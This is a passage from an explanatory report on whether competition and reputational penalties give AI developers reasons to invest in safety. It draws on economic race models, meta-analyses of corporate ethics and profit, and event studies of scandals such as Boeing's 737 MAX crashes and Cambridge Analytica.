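Tsoy attributes the different result to Laufer and colleagues' simpler cost function, and to their not modeling bargaining or competition between clients. The results seem to differ because the downstream companies respond differently when the upstream company skimps on safety. Tsoy's clients restore safety to the level they want, so a weak minimum doesn't require anything more of them. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the specialist always adds 0.25 unless a rule makes it add more. Without the rule, a developer that skimps gets a less safe product and less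 revenue, and the weak minimum removes most of that penalty. Laufer and colleagues leave open how competition among specialists or among developers would change their results.

### When being first is the prize

Competition looks much more dangerous if the main reward goes to whoever finishes first. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety while racing to build artificial general intelligence. In the model, splitting the industry's resources among more firms shifts spending toward speed, so the technology arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe. Above a critical market size, firms keep racing even though achieving the technology has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains in an account by the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026)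 that a firm that stays out would suffer the catastrophe anyway, so it may as well try to win.

The size of a potential catastrophe may not deter developers from racing. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a race in which a catastrophe harms every competitor equally. However large that harm is, it cancels out when each competitor decides whether to move first. A reputational loss does not cancel out if it falls only on the company at fault. Reputation could therefore deter a developer from causing a scandal it would survive, while doing little about a disaster that would ruin the whole industry.

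Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, gives illustrative numbers for such a race. The model covers the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three competing developers get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common limit on each developer's compute for capability research would lengthen the period to 69 months and cut the chance to about 4%. Removing the contest for the prize would close over 90% of the gap between those two probabilities, even if each developer still ignored the risk it creates for the others.

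In this model, spending more on safety helps less than slowing down. If every developer raised safety's share of its compute from 5% to 25% but kept racing, the chance of catastrophe would still be 54%. The 75% figure is an assumed input, and the developers' goal does not include income from customers. Gan's results therefore show how strong the pressure to race could be without customer reputation, but not how much reputation would reduce it.

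When one developer credibly commits to more safety work, its rivals may slow down, according to the Harris School account. In Gan's model they slow only partially, and most of the benefit requires a rule that binds every developer.

The effect of the number of rivals is less certain than these papers suggest. *Competitively Irresponsible* (Polborn, 2025) finds that the danger comes from having at least two competitors, and that further ones make the race less reckless. Polborn also co-developed the 2026 model, in which more firms mean more risk. Gan finds that each developer races harder when there are more of them, but this result depends on the assumption that adding developers does not by itself add to the industry's total risk. If each new developer adds its own risk, each may slow down, though total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates.

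Profit-seeking rivals can also restrain themselves without any help from customers. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can speed up or pause at any time, while safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed *g* (a firm's top speed is 1). If the leading firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. The outcome depends on the effective hazard, a measure of how likely disaster is if both firms race:

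- Below (1 − *g*)(α − β), racing pays too well for the firms to keep to a safe pace.
- Above (1 − *g*)α, unconditional racing is no longer stable, because the leader gains by slowing down even if its rival does not. Keeping to a safe pace is stable.
- In between, either outcome is possible. Both firms would prefer the safe pace, but each will race if it expects the other to.

With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the two thresholds are 0.5 and 1. Restraint is easier when the firms are patient and safety knowledge advances quickly. It is harder when they can hide new models from each other, because a firm that speeds up can then build a larger lead before its rival responds.

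### Which assumptions decide the result

The models disagree mainly because they make different assumptions about how much safety work slows a company down. Tsoy assumes that more safety data never makes a model less useful or delays its release, so a client that prevents accidents has lower costs than its rivals. In the Chicago model, everything a firm spends on safety reduces its speed. Competition tends to raise safety spending under the first assumption and lower it under the second.

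Competition rewards a company for preventing accidents if it would have to pay for them soon, while it still needs its customers. If the harm falls on third parties, or comes after one developer has already won, a careful company pays for prevention and its rivals share the benefit.

Both kinds of competition can affect the same developer. Making a coding agent more reliable fits Tsoy's assumptions fairly well, since clients notice failures and may switch. Delaying a more capable model to study whether it might escape control fits the Chicago model better, because the developer loses part of its lead while most of the benefit goes to others. A developer under pressure from rivals could therefore spend more on reliability and less on studying loss of control, and its customers might see only the improvement in reliability.

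## What meta-analyses say about ethics and profit

If customers and investors reward good conduct, ethical companies should earn more than others. Researchers have looked for this pattern since the 1970s, in ordinary industries rather than at AI developers. They usually find that ethical companies do slightly better. They disagree about whether selective publication creates part of this result, and few of their studies can establish whether ethical conduct raises profits or more profitable companies can afford to spend more on it.

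### How researchers pool the studies

A meta-analysis statistically pools many studies of the same question. Studies of ethics and profit measure both ethical conduct and financial success in many ways. *Strategic CSR* (Vishwanathan, van Oosterhout and colleagues, 2020) pooled 344 studies of corporate social responsibility (CSR), meaning company activities that appear to further some social good. Researchers in these studies measured CSR using rating agencies' scores, toxic emissions, charitable donations, or managers' answers about their own company. They measured financial success using accounting figures, such as return on assets (profit divided by the value of everything a company owns), or market figures, such as market value relative to book value.

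Many researchers take their ethics scores from the rating firm Kinder, Lydenberg and Domini (KLD). *Evidence on social and financial performance* (Berchicci and King, 2020) describes how KLD originally raised a company's score for strengths and lowered it for weaknesses in employee relations, products, community relations, the environment and diversity. KLD also lowered the score for involvement in nuclear power, military contracts or South Africa. A high score can therefore reflect very different kinds of good conduct.

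Most studies report a correlation, *r*, between the two measures. A correlation of 1 would mean that ethics scores predict financial success perfectly, and 0 that they predict nothing. A negative one would mean that ethical companies tend to do worse. A meta-analysis averages the correlations, usually giving larger studies more weight:

$$\bar r = \frac{\sum n_i r_i}{\sum n_i}$$

Here *r*<sub>i</sub> is the correlation in study *i* and *n*<sub>i</sub> is its number of observations. If the correlation is 0.30 in a study of 100 companies and 0.05 in a study of 900, the pooled correlation is 0.075.

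Both measures contain errors, and random errors hide part of a true correlation. Some researchers therefore correct the average upward:

$$\rho = \frac{\bar r}{\sqrt{R_x R_y}}$$

*R*<sub>x</sub> and *R*<sub>y</sub> are the reliabilities of the two measures, meaning the share of their variation that reflects real differences between companies. If both are 0.5, the correction doubles the correlation. The correction is reasonable if the errors are random. But if raters favor profitable companies, their bias creates a correlation of its own, which the correction enlarges.

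### Why the averages differ

Orlitzky, Schmidt and Rynes (2003), in *Corporate social and financial performance*, pooled 52 studies with 33,878 observations and concluded that corporate virtue is likely to pay off. According to Kurtz (2008), their corrected correlation between social and financial performance was 0.36. By 2009 there were 251 studies, and their weighted average correlation was only 0.11. It was even smaller for studies from the most recent decade.

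Orlitzky and colleagues' correction for measurement error explains most of this drop. Without it, their average was 0.18, the figure that Vishwanathan and colleagues use for comparison.

The rest of the gap probably comes from differences between the studies in each pool. Vishwanathan and colleagues, whose average is 0.07, point out that 35% of Orlitzky and colleagues' data came from self-reports, compared with 9% of theirs. The average correlation is 0.13 when companies describe their own ethics in surveys and 0.05 when outsiders rate them. A manager whose company is doing well may describe everything about it favorably. Orlitzky and colleagues also found a stronger link when researchers measured ethics by a company's reputation for it, and profitability could improve that reputation in the same way.

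The link also seems to be weakening. Even with objective measures, Vishwanathan and colleagues found an average of 0.14 in studies published before 1998 and 0.03 in later ones. They suggest that ethical programs have become so common that they no longer set a company apart.

An older argument predicts roughly this result. Rost and Ehrmann (2014), in *Reporting Biases in Empirical Management Research*, attribute it to Abagail McWilliams and Donald Siegel, who expected ethical and ordinary companies to earn the same rate of profit. If ethical companies earned more, others would copy them until the advantage disappeared. Similarly, in Besley and Ghatak's model, the ethical product sells for just enough to cover its extra cost. A correlation near zero could therefore mean that some customers pay more for ethical products, but competition keeps the extra price equal to the extra cost.

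Counting studies by result gives a more favorable impression than averaging their results. Across about 2,200 studies from the 1970s to 2014, roughly 90% found no negative link, but that figure includes studies that found no link at all. Among the studies that earlier reviewers had sorted by result, 48% were positive, 7% were negative, and 45% were neutral or mixed. A simple count also gives a study of 50 companies the same weight as one of 5,000.

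A correlation of 0.11 accounts for about 1.2% of the variation in financial results between companies, because 0.11² is 0.0121. If both measures follow a bell curve, a company with above-average ethics has about a 53.5% chance of above-average results, compared with 50% if there were no correlation. With a correlation of 0.36, the chance would be 62%.

Even a weak correlation between ethics and profit can mean a large difference in profit. Suppose the standard deviation of return on assets, roughly how far a typical company is from the average, is five percentage points. A company one standard deviation above average in ethics would then earn about 0.55 percentage points more than average, or about $550 million a year on assets of $100 billion. Becoming more ethical would produce this gain only if ethics caused the higher returns.

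### How much of the link runs through reputation

Vishwanathan and colleagues also estimated the strength of four routes by which ethics might raise profit. Ethical conduct could improve a company's reputation, reduce its risks or make it more innovative. It could also lead existing employees, customers, investors and officials to return good treatment, for example by staying loyal or lending on better terms. Each figure below is the change, in standard deviations, associated with an increase of one standard deviation in the previous step.

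| Route | From ethics to the route | From the route to financial results | Both steps combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better reputation | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| Repayment of good treatment | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.002 |
| Lower risk | −0.04 | −0.09 | 0.004 |
| More innovation | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.004 |

Together the four routes explain about 20% of the link between ethics and financial results. Reputation alone explains about 7%. Adding the second route, which also includes some of the ways customers and investors reward good conduct, brings the total to nearly 10%.

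These figures may understate the role of reputation, because some studies measured it by a company's advertising budget or the size of its public affairs staff, which are poor measures of trust. Poorly measured reputation could also account for part of the unexplained 80%. But when Vishwanathan and colleagues used only studies that followed companies over time, the reputation route lost its statistical support, while the other three routes did not. They think a shortage of data may be the reason.

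Good works improve a company's reputation mainly if they are visible to a wide audience. Vishwanathan and colleagues give the examples of donating to charity, joining the United Nations Global Compact (a voluntary pledge for businesses) and publishing more information. They note that companies may also use donations to draw attention away from misconduct. An AI developer that wanted a better reputation at the lowest cost might therefore fund a public charity instead of a year's work on bioweapon safeguards, which few outsiders would notice.

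The data do not show that companies gain much more from treating customers well than from protecting outsiders. When the original studies control for factors such as company size, the average correlation with financial results is 0.04 for programs that benefit customers, 0.03 for those that benefit employees or communities, and 0.02 for those that protect the natural environment. This counts slightly against the view that markets reward customer safety and neglect third-party safety. But all of these correlations are tiny, and some environmental programs pay off without any goodwill from outsiders, since reducing waste, for instance, can also lower production costs.

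### Studies that never appear

Even these small averages may be too high because of publication bias, the distortion that arises when researchers and journals are more likely to publish welcome or significant results. Orlitzky and colleagues checked for it by estimating how many unpublished studies with contrary results would overturn their conclusion. According to Kurtz, it would take as many as 1,000. Rost and Ehrmann object that such a number does not show how large the bias is or what effect would remain without it.

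Rost and Ehrmann used a funnel plot, which places each study on a graph according to its result and its precision. Large, precise studies should cluster around the true effect, and small ones should scatter evenly on both sides of it. If researchers don't publish small studies with disappointing results, one side of the funnel will be sparse. In the 162 studies that Rost and Ehrmann collected up to the end of 2009, the side with negative and weak results was sparse.

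They also tested for this with a regression:

$$z_i = \beta_0 + \beta_1\frac{1}{SE_i} + \varepsilon_i$$

*SE*<sub>i</sub> is the standard error of study *i*, a measure of its imprecision, and *z*<sub>i</sub> is the study's result divided by that standard error. The last term is random noise. For a very imprecise study, 1/*SE*<sub>i</sub> is close to zero, so its *z* should be zero on average. If such studies tend to report positive results, β₀ is above zero, which suggests bias. β₁ is the effect that remains after allowing for the bias.

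β₀ was positive and statistically significant in all six versions of this test. The remaining effect ranged from −0.006 to 0.029 and was significant in only two.

A second method adds mirror images of the published studies to fill the gaps in the funnel. Rost and Ehrmann used it on their own collection and on two earlier ones, the second by Margolis, Elfenbein and Walsh:

| Collection | Average correlation before adjustment | After adjustment |
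|---|---|---|
| Rost and Ehrmann, 162 studies | 0.090 | 0.033 |
| Orlitzky and colleagues, 51 studies | 0.235 | 0.124 |
| Margolis, Elfenbein and Walsh, 148 studies | 0.133 | 0.037 to 0.051 |

The University of Zurich quotes Rost as saying that no significant correlation remained in the two earlier collections. In the paper, however, the corrected effect was still significant in three of the nine tests on those collections.

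Rost and Ehrmann also found that 72% of studies in frequently cited journals (those with a high impact factor) reported a significant benefit, compared with 30% in other journals. The share was 54% for journal articles and 27% for working papers, though much of that gap disappeared after they controlled for other differences. Studies that did not control for a company's industry or other fixed characteristics found significant benefits about twice as often as those that did.

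The reported link between ethics and profit also varies with the journal's field. Orlitzky (2011), in *Institutional Logics in the Study of Organizations*, found an average corrected correlation of 0.49 in journals about business and society, and a lower but still positive 0.22 in economics, finance and accounting journals. Economists may use stricter methods, or researchers who study business ethics may be more inclined to believe that it is profitable.

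Vishwanathan and colleagues found no publication bias in the 344 studies they analyzed. Their funnel plot was symmetrical, and three adjustments changed the average correlation by only about 0.01.

A lopsided funnel can also have causes other than publication bias, as Rost and Ehrmann acknowledge. One possible cause appears in Vishwanathan and colleagues' data on correlations that hold other factors constant. Samples that used surveys had about 190 observations each and an average correlation of 0.10, while those that used records of actual conduct had about 910 observations each and an average of 0.02. Such a mixture would shift the small studies to one side of the funnel even if researchers published everything.

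The two teams disagree more about the cause of the high published correlations than about the size of the true link. After correcting for bias, Rost and Ehrmann get 0.033. Vishwanathan and colleagues see no bias, but their average also falls to 0.03 when they hold other factors constant.

Newer meta-analyses still disagree. *How Does ESG Performance Affect Earnings?* (2025), a bachelor's thesis at Charles University in Prague, pools 44 studies published after 2015 on American and European companies and their environmental, social and governance (ESG) scores. After correcting for publication bias, it finds that the average effect of ESG scores on return on assets is statistically indistinguishable from zero. *Demystifying the impact of moderators in the corporate sustainability performance and firm performance relationship* (April 2026), a meta-analysis of 82 studies, finds a significant positive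 link and no publication bias.

The two results may be compatible. The thesis covers a single accounting measure in rich economies, while the April paper covers financial performance in general. A link can also be statistically significant but very small.

### Returns to investors

Investors can also test whether ethics is profitable by comparing the returns of ESG funds with those of ordinary funds. In research published between 2015 and 2020, the two kinds of fund performed about equally on average, and roughly one study in three found that ESG investing did better. Berchicci and King report that Michael Porter, Mark Kramer and George Serafeim, who are usually enthusiastic about the business case for ethics, concluded in 2019 that no study had credibly linked social performance to abnormal stock returns.

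*Replication package for "No free ESG lunch?"* (Gasteiger, 2026) provides more recent data, with 39 differences in annual returns from 85 studies published between 2014 and 2025. These are easier to interpret than correlations because an investor can compare them directly with a fund's fees.

But equal returns do not show that investors ignore ethics. If many investors want to own an ethical company, they bid up its share price. The company can then raise money more cheaply, but anyone who buys at the higher price should expect a lower return. A fund's returns are therefore a poor guide to what a company gains from being ethical.

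### Ethics as a result of profit

A profitable company can afford to give money away, pay its staff well and clean up its factories, so ethics and profit would be positively correlated even if ethics earned the company nothing. Orlitzky and colleagues believed that each causes the other, in what Kurtz describes as a virtuous cycle. The April 2026 meta-analysis finds that good conduct predicts better financial performance later, but does not confirm the reverse.

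The order of events is some evidence of causation, but not proof. Capable managers might improve a company's safety record this year and its profits next year without one causing the other. A company that expects a good year may also start spending before the profits arrive. In Vishwanathan and colleagues' data, studies that use statistical methods designed to deal with such problems have an average correlation of 0.02, compared with 0.03 for other studies.

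Berchicci and King took a different approach, starting with six influential papers that had reached conflicting conclusions even though all six used KLD ratings and appeared in the same journal. One found that ethical companies were more profitable. Another controlled for research spending, since companies that do a lot of research may be both more ethical and more profitable, and found no link. The papers also differed in which ratings they counted, how they measured financial success, and whether they compared companies with each other or with their own past.

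Berchicci and King therefore ran 3,200 combinations of these choices on one set of data covering 2,024 American companies between 1991 and 2015. When they measured financial success by return on assets, half of the combinations showed a significant positive link between ethics and success, 47% showed no significant link and 3% showed a significant negative one.

The most important choice in Berchicci and King's analysis was whether to compare different companies or the same company over time. Across companies, higher ratings usually went with higher profits. Within the same company from year to year, a higher rating went with lower profits in almost every version of the analysis, though the link was rarely statistically significant.

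This weakens the case that ethics causes profit, since permanent differences between companies, such as good management, could produce the first pattern but not the second. It does not rule the idea out, because a reputation may take years to build, while the costs come immediately. Ratings also contain errors, which obscure small yearly changes more than lasting differences between companies.

In 2015, the economist Caroline Flammer compared American companies where shareholder proposals for ethical measures, such as a new environmental policy, narrowly passed with companies where they narrowly failed. A company where a proposal gets 51% of the vote is probably much like one where a similar proposal gets 49%, so which of them passes it is close to chance. The companies where proposals narrowly passed did better, both in their share price around the vote and in their later accounting results.

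Prior profits cannot easily explain this result, because profitable companies should be about as common just below the line as just above it. It is therefore better evidence than any average correlation that ethics can cause profit. But it applies only to proposals that about half of the shareholders supported. Most ethical proposals get far fewer votes, and shareholders are presumably more willing to support a measure if they expect it to pay for itself. Flammer's result is therefore weak evidence about whether measures that are expensive for the company and mainly protect strangers are profitable.

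### From ordinary companies to AI developers

None of these averages shows whether an AI developer would earn back the next dollar it spends on protecting third parties. Suppose a developer spends $100 million on making its products reliable, which brings in an extra $180 million from customers, and another $100 million on safeguards against bioweapon misuse, which bring in $40 million. The developer ends up $20 million better off than a company that does neither, so its safety work appears profitable, even though it lost $60 million on the misuse safeguards.

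Such losses would be even harder to see in real data, because companies choose their own programs. They mostly adopt those they expect to be able to afford, so costly measures that benefit outsiders may rarely appear in the data. Vishwanathan and colleagues give examples including family-friendly employment policies, waste reduction and charitable gifts. OpenAI's new monitoring is a much heavier burden than most such programs, as is delaying a major training run.

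Companies also behave well for different reasons, and Rost and Ehrmann distinguish three, following the economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole. A company may do good because it expects to profit, because customers or investors are willing to pay for it, or because its managers care about a cause. Profit should usually rise in the first case and fall in the third. An average mixes all three, so it cannot show what happens to profit when a developer's managers pay for safety research that no customer has asked for.

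The companies in these studies also differ from AI developers in ways that could affect the link between ethics and profit. One of the six papers that Berchicci and King examined, by Clyde Hull and Sandra Rothenberg, found that ethics was associated with better financial results only at companies that spent little on research and development. Frontier developers spend enormous amounts on it. Berchicci and King's own tests did not firmly establish this pattern, but it is a reason to be cautious about applying the overall average to AI.

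Even among ordinary companies, the average hides a wide range. Vishwanathan and colleagues estimate that the true correlation mostly lies between −0.14 and 0.27, depending on the setting, and an AI developer could fall anywhere in that range. Another of the six papers separated how companies treat the groups they deal with from the positions they take on social issues. The first was associated with higher shareholder value and the second with lower. This shows how one average can combine a benefit and a cost, although the paper's division differs from the one between customer safety and third-party safety, because its first category included communities and the environment.

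Defenders of reputation can fairly reply that the studies measure profit after companies have paid for their ethical programs. A correlation of zero therefore means that companies with the programs did about as well as companies without them. If good conduct generally reduced profits by much, the correlation should be clearly negative. None of the large meta-analyses finds that, so the claim that spending money on ethics always puts a company at a competitive disadvantage looks wrong.

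This reply also has limits, because the KLD data began with about 650 companies, mostly members of the S&P 500, a list of large American firms. It would leave out companies that ruined themselves with expensive principles and start-ups that lost a race before they were large enough to be rated. Safety spending may endanger an AI developer most when a rival is close behind, and these studies do not isolate that situation.

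The averages also leave out what happens when customers learn of serious misconduct. In the pool of 251 studies, only revealed misdeeds markedly changed the results, which suggests that companies lose more from being caught than they gain from behaving well. Without such a scandal, managers who already want to protect strangers can probably do so to some extent without lowering profit, but the average reward is too small to motivate managers who don't.

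## Which misconduct costs a company its reputation

A scandal directly tests a company's reputation. Customers and investors learn of the misconduct within days, and researchers can then see who leaves and how far the share price falls. In the condition for cutting safety work, the reaction of customers and investors determines *L*, the share of its margin that a company loses after exposure.

Studies since the 1990s have mostly found that companies' reputations suffer a lot when they cheat people they trade with and little when they harm anyone else. If AI developers fit this pattern, reputation protects customer safety much better than third-party safety. Some newer studies dispute this pattern, though, and several famous scandals fit it badly.

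### Measuring the penalty

A reputational penalty is the value a company loses after misconduct because others trade with it on worse terms. Customers buy less or ask for discounts, and lenders charge more interest. Companies don't list these losses in their accounts, so researchers calculate them by subtracting fines, damages and repair costs from the fall in market value.

The fall comes from an event study, which compares a share's movement around a piece of news with what the market would predict. The abnormal return of company *i* on day *t* is

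$$AR_{i,t} = R_{i,t} - \alpha_i - \beta_i R_{m,t}$$

Here *R*<sub>i,t</sub> is the share's return and *R*<sub>m,t</sub> is the market's. Researchers estimate α and β from earlier prices to capture how the share usually moves with the market. If α is 0 and β is 1.5, the share should fall 1.5% when the market falls 1%. If it falls 11.5% that day on news of a scandal, its abnormal return is −10%.

If a company worth $100 billion loses $10 billion in market value when its misconduct becomes public, and fines, damages and repairs come to $3 billion, the reputational penalty is the other $7 billion.

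Each step can go wrong, because rumors may lower the share price before the announcement and investors may misjudge the eventual fine. The remainder can also include lost profit from the misconduct itself. For example, a bank that has to stop selling a bad insurance policy loses that income even if its customers still trust it.

### Fraud and false accounts

In 1993, the economists Jonathan Karpoff and John Lott published a study of 132 cases of alleged or actual corporate fraud from 1978 to 1987. The University of Washington, where Karpoff worked, reports that companies accused of defrauding private parties lost an average of $60.8 million in market value. Fines, restitution and other legal costs made up 5.5% of that, or about $3.3 million. Karpoff and Lott attributed the rest to lost sales and higher costs.

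Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, examined 585 companies that US regulators had pursued for misstating their finances. Legal penalties averaged $23.5 million. Estimating the reputational loss from false accounts requires an extra subtraction, because part of the fall in share price only reverses the inflation the false accounts had caused. That part is about 25% of the loss in market value, and expected legal penalties are another 8.8%. The remaining 66.6% is lost reputation, more than 7.5 times the legal penalties.

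Part of that loss comes from customers. CFA Institute's *Corporate Fraud and the Value of Reputations in the Product Market* (2014) summarizes a comparison of 168 fraudulent companies with 168 similar ones. The researchers tracked whether each company's large customers left after the fraud came out, and how much the remaining ones bought. The fraud was costly for customers as well as suppliers. A customer that has built its operations around one supplier may therefore stay with it despite a scandal.

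After Enron collapsed in 2001, Karpoff argued that the market disciplines fraud better than new regulation would. Enron still had profitable operations, but they depended on other energy traders trusting it to honor its deals. When traders lost that trust, the legitimate business failed too. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, depended almost entirely on its credibility and was losing clients before a court convicted it of obstructing justice in 2002, a verdict the Supreme Court later overturned.

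Published estimates of these losses are probably too large on average. In *Financial Crime and Punishment*, De Batz and Kočenda (2023) pooled 480 estimates from 111 event studies of financial crime, covering about 32,500 disclosures in 17 countries. The average published fall was 4.8% over the days around the news. Correcting for publication bias reduced it to 2.1%. They describe the published losses as exaggerated more than threefold. That fits their daily figures (1.8% against 0.5%) better than these totals, which differ by a factor of about 2.3. Both totals include expected legal costs, so the reputational loss is even smaller.

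De Batz and Kočenda also cite an estimate that US authorities eventually catch and sanction only 3.5% of financial misrepresentations. The chance of exposure, *q*, can therefore be low even for misconduct that regulators look for.

### Pollution

Pollution mostly harms people who buy nothing from the polluter. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found that companies that broke environmental laws lost market value roughly equal to their legal penalties. They concluded that the law, much more than reputation, disciplines polluters.

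The asset manager Mirova's *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* summarizes evidence from 478 violations between 1980 and 2000. Share prices fell by an average of 1.69% after first reports of an allegation and 1.58% after formal charges. Where the size of the penalty was known, the average fine or damage award was $13.2 million, and the average cost of cleanup or legal compliance was $93.6 million. Share prices fell more for companies that later paid larger fines or damages, while the type of harm made no clear difference.

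Polluters' legal penalties averaged 2.26% of company value, but their average loss in value was only 0.62%. This gap is more likely to reflect late news coverage than a gain in reputation, because some cases first reached the newspapers at settlement, when many investors already knew about them. Without those cases, reputational damage made up about a fifth of the loss, but it was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

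Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, repeated the analysis with more recent data. Share prices fell less, and the average reputational penalty was still insignificant. Wehrly worked on both papers, so the replication is not fully independent.

Customers have little selfish reason to punish a polluter, because a factory that poisons a river can still make steel as strong as any other. They have more reason to avoid a supplier that lied to another customer, because it might lie to them too. This difference is also a problem for Karpoff's argument against more regulation after Enron. If companies lose reputation for fraud but hardly any for pollution, the case for leaving discipline to the market covers only fraud.

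### A cleaner test in Britain

Reputational losses are hard to measure in American cases because the news comes out in pieces. A company may disclose an investigation in March, face charges the next year and settle with its shareholders two years later. *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2017) avoids this problem by studying British cases from 2001 to early 2011. The financial regulator and the London Stock Exchange normally announced nothing until they had finished a case and set the penalty. Shareholder lawsuits were also very rare, so investors learned of the misconduct and its full legal cost on the same day.

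Armour and colleagues started with 341 cases and kept 40, after removing individuals, unlisted companies, leaked investigations, and announcements that coincided with other company news or left the compensation unclear. In 26 of the 40, the misconduct harmed customers or investors, for example through the sale of unsuitable mortgage products. In the other 14, it harmed third parties, for example through weak checks against money laundering. The averages below are percentages of market value over three days.

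| Who was harmed | Abnormal change in share price | Fine | Compensation | Change left after legal costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers or investors (26 cases) | −2.62% | 0.13% | 0.18% | −2.31% |
| Third parties (14 cases) | +0.24% | 0.19% | none | +0.43% |
| All 40 cases | −1.68% | 0.15% | 0.12% | −1.41% |

Harming customers or investors cost a company 2.31% of its value beyond what it had to pay. Companies that harmed third parties gained value, but the gain was not statistically significant. Fines were higher in the third-party cases, so lenient regulators do not explain the difference.

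Armour and colleagues report that reputational losses were about nine times the size of fines alone (1.41% against 0.15%). The losses were about five times the size of fines and compensation combined.

They also tested whether the losses reflected profits that companies would no longer earn from the misconduct. If so, share prices should have fallen further after clearly profitable misconduct, such as mis-selling, than after misconduct that was not clearly profitable, such as careless handling of customers' data. They found no such difference.

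However, half of the 14 third-party cases were failures to report transactions properly to the regulator, and some brought fines of only £100,000 for large banks such as HSBC and UBS. Customers could ignore such offenses and still care about serious harm. The sample is also very small, and the published statistics imply a margin of error of more than two percentage points, so the data don't rule out a reputational loss of up to about 1.8% in third-party cases. Controlling for company size, industry, the size of the penalty and the financial crisis roughly halves the gap between the two groups, to 1.5 points, though it remains significant.

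The British figures also suggest that the earlier illustrations overstated the reputational loss from exposure, which they set at 20% of a company's margin. With a loss of 2.31% instead, a 5% yearly chance of exposure and a 10% interest rate, a developer would need a margin of about $87 billion a year to make $1 billion of yearly safety work worth keeping. A grave AI scandal would presumably cost more than a mis-sold mortgage product. But if companies really lose no reputation for harming third parties, no margin would be large enough for reputation alone to justify the safety work.

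In a VoxEU column, Armour, Mayer and Polo concluded that fines should be much greater for wrongs against third parties, because the market punishes such wrongs so little.

### Studies that dispute the pattern

Mining companies provide the strongest evidence that harming strangers can be expensive for a company. In *The Value of Names*, Kreitmeir, Lane and Raschky collected 20 years of data on assassinations of activists connected with mining projects. The victims were not customers or investors, and none of the companies in the study faced a legal penalty, so there were no fines to separate from the reputational losses.

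Kreitmeir and colleagues compared mining companies named in coverage of a killing with others in the same country and sector. The median named company lost more than $100 million in market value over ten days, and the losses persisted. Hedge funds and similar investors sold their shares. Companies linked to a killing signed 32% fewer new contracts and gained 39% fewer new corporate customers from North America and Europe.

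The penalty depended on publicity. It disappeared when other big stories filled the news, and companies that operated near a killing but were not named in the coverage had no significant losses. Buyers of copper or lithium are businesses that could have ignored the killings, so their reaction is good evidence that some customers punish harm to outsiders.

Yet the killings continued. They were more common where governments depended heavily on mining royalties, and some of the killers, such as paramilitaries, did not work for the companies. Kreitmeir and colleagues suggest that local interests can outweigh market pressure. An AI developer has more control than a distant mine owner because it chooses its own safeguards, but it too cannot control who tries to misuse its model.

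Evidence from a broader range of bad news also casts doubt on the pattern. In *Corporate goodness and shareholder wealth*, Krüger (2015) found that investors react strongly and negatively to bad news about a company's social responsibility. According to Mirova's *Corporate Goodness and Shareholder Wealth*, the study covered 2,116 good and bad events, and share prices fell especially far when the news involved harm to communities or the environment. But these falls partly reflect the expected cost of fines and lawsuits. Krüger also found stronger reactions to news with more legal and economic content, so legal costs could explain much of the result.

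Muktadir-Al-Mukit (2026), in *Signalling ESG Misconduct*, studied 44,859 news items about environmental, social and governance incidents and found losses of up to $89.78 million. This study, too, measures only the total loss, so it cannot separate reputational damage from legal penalties.

The mining study is harder to reconcile with the others, but severity and clear blame may matter as well as who the victim is. A late transaction report harms nobody in particular, and few people would stop buying from a company over a breached pollution permit. The murder of an activist is unmistakably wrong, and the victim and date are known. If this explanation is right, an AI developer's reputation could suffer from a vivid harm to a stranger, provided that reporters can trace the harm to a particular model.

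### What happened after four famous scandals

An event study measures what investors expect in the first few days. Sales and share prices a year later show whether customers left, although by then many other things have affected the company. The table's figures are approximate, and Boeing's end in December 2019 to exclude the pandemic. The market column shows the S&P 500 over the same period as the later share price.

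| Scandal | First fall in share price | Share price about a year later | Market over the same period | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equifax data breach, September 2017 | 35% in six trading days | 5% lower | 16% higher | Up 1% in 2018 |
| Facebook and Cambridge Analytica, March 2018 | 18% in seven trading days | 10% lower | 3% higher | Up 37% in 2018 |
| Boeing's second 737 MAX crash, March 2019 | 11% in two days | 23% lower | 18% higher | Down 24% in 2019 |
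| Advertiser boycott of Facebook, June 2020 | 8% in one day | 45% higher | 39% higher | Up 22% in 2020 |

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software acting on a single faulty sensor repeatedly pushed the nose down. Regulators grounded the plane around the world, and in the United States it stayed grounded for 20 months. Boeing's net orders fell from 893 aircraft in 2018 to minus 87 in 2019, when cancellations and accounting adjustments outnumbered new orders.

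Boeing's market value fell by about $55 billion between the second 737 MAX crash and the end of 2019. In January 2020, the company put the cost of the crisis at $18.6 billion, including compensation for airlines and extra production costs. Subtracting that cost from the fall in market value leaves about $36 billion, but this is a poor measure of lost reputation. Regulators had grounded the plane, so Boeing could not deliver it even to customers who still trusted the company. The grounding probably caused much of the remaining $36 billion loss.

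Airlines later returned to Boeing, which took more than 1,300 net orders in 2023, partly because its only large rival, Airbus, had a waiting list of several years. In January 2024, a panel blew off a 737 MAX in flight, and investigators found that the plane had left the factory without the bolts meant to hold the panel in place. Even a huge loss after the crashes had not led Boeing to take adequate care in its factories.

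In March 2018, newspapers revealed that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on millions of Facebook users through a personality quiz. Facebook later put the number at up to 87 million. The company's market value fell by about $95 billion in seven trading days. Its legal costs eventually included a $5 billion fine from the Federal Trade Commission, $100 million to the Securities and Exchange Commission and a $725 million settlement with users.

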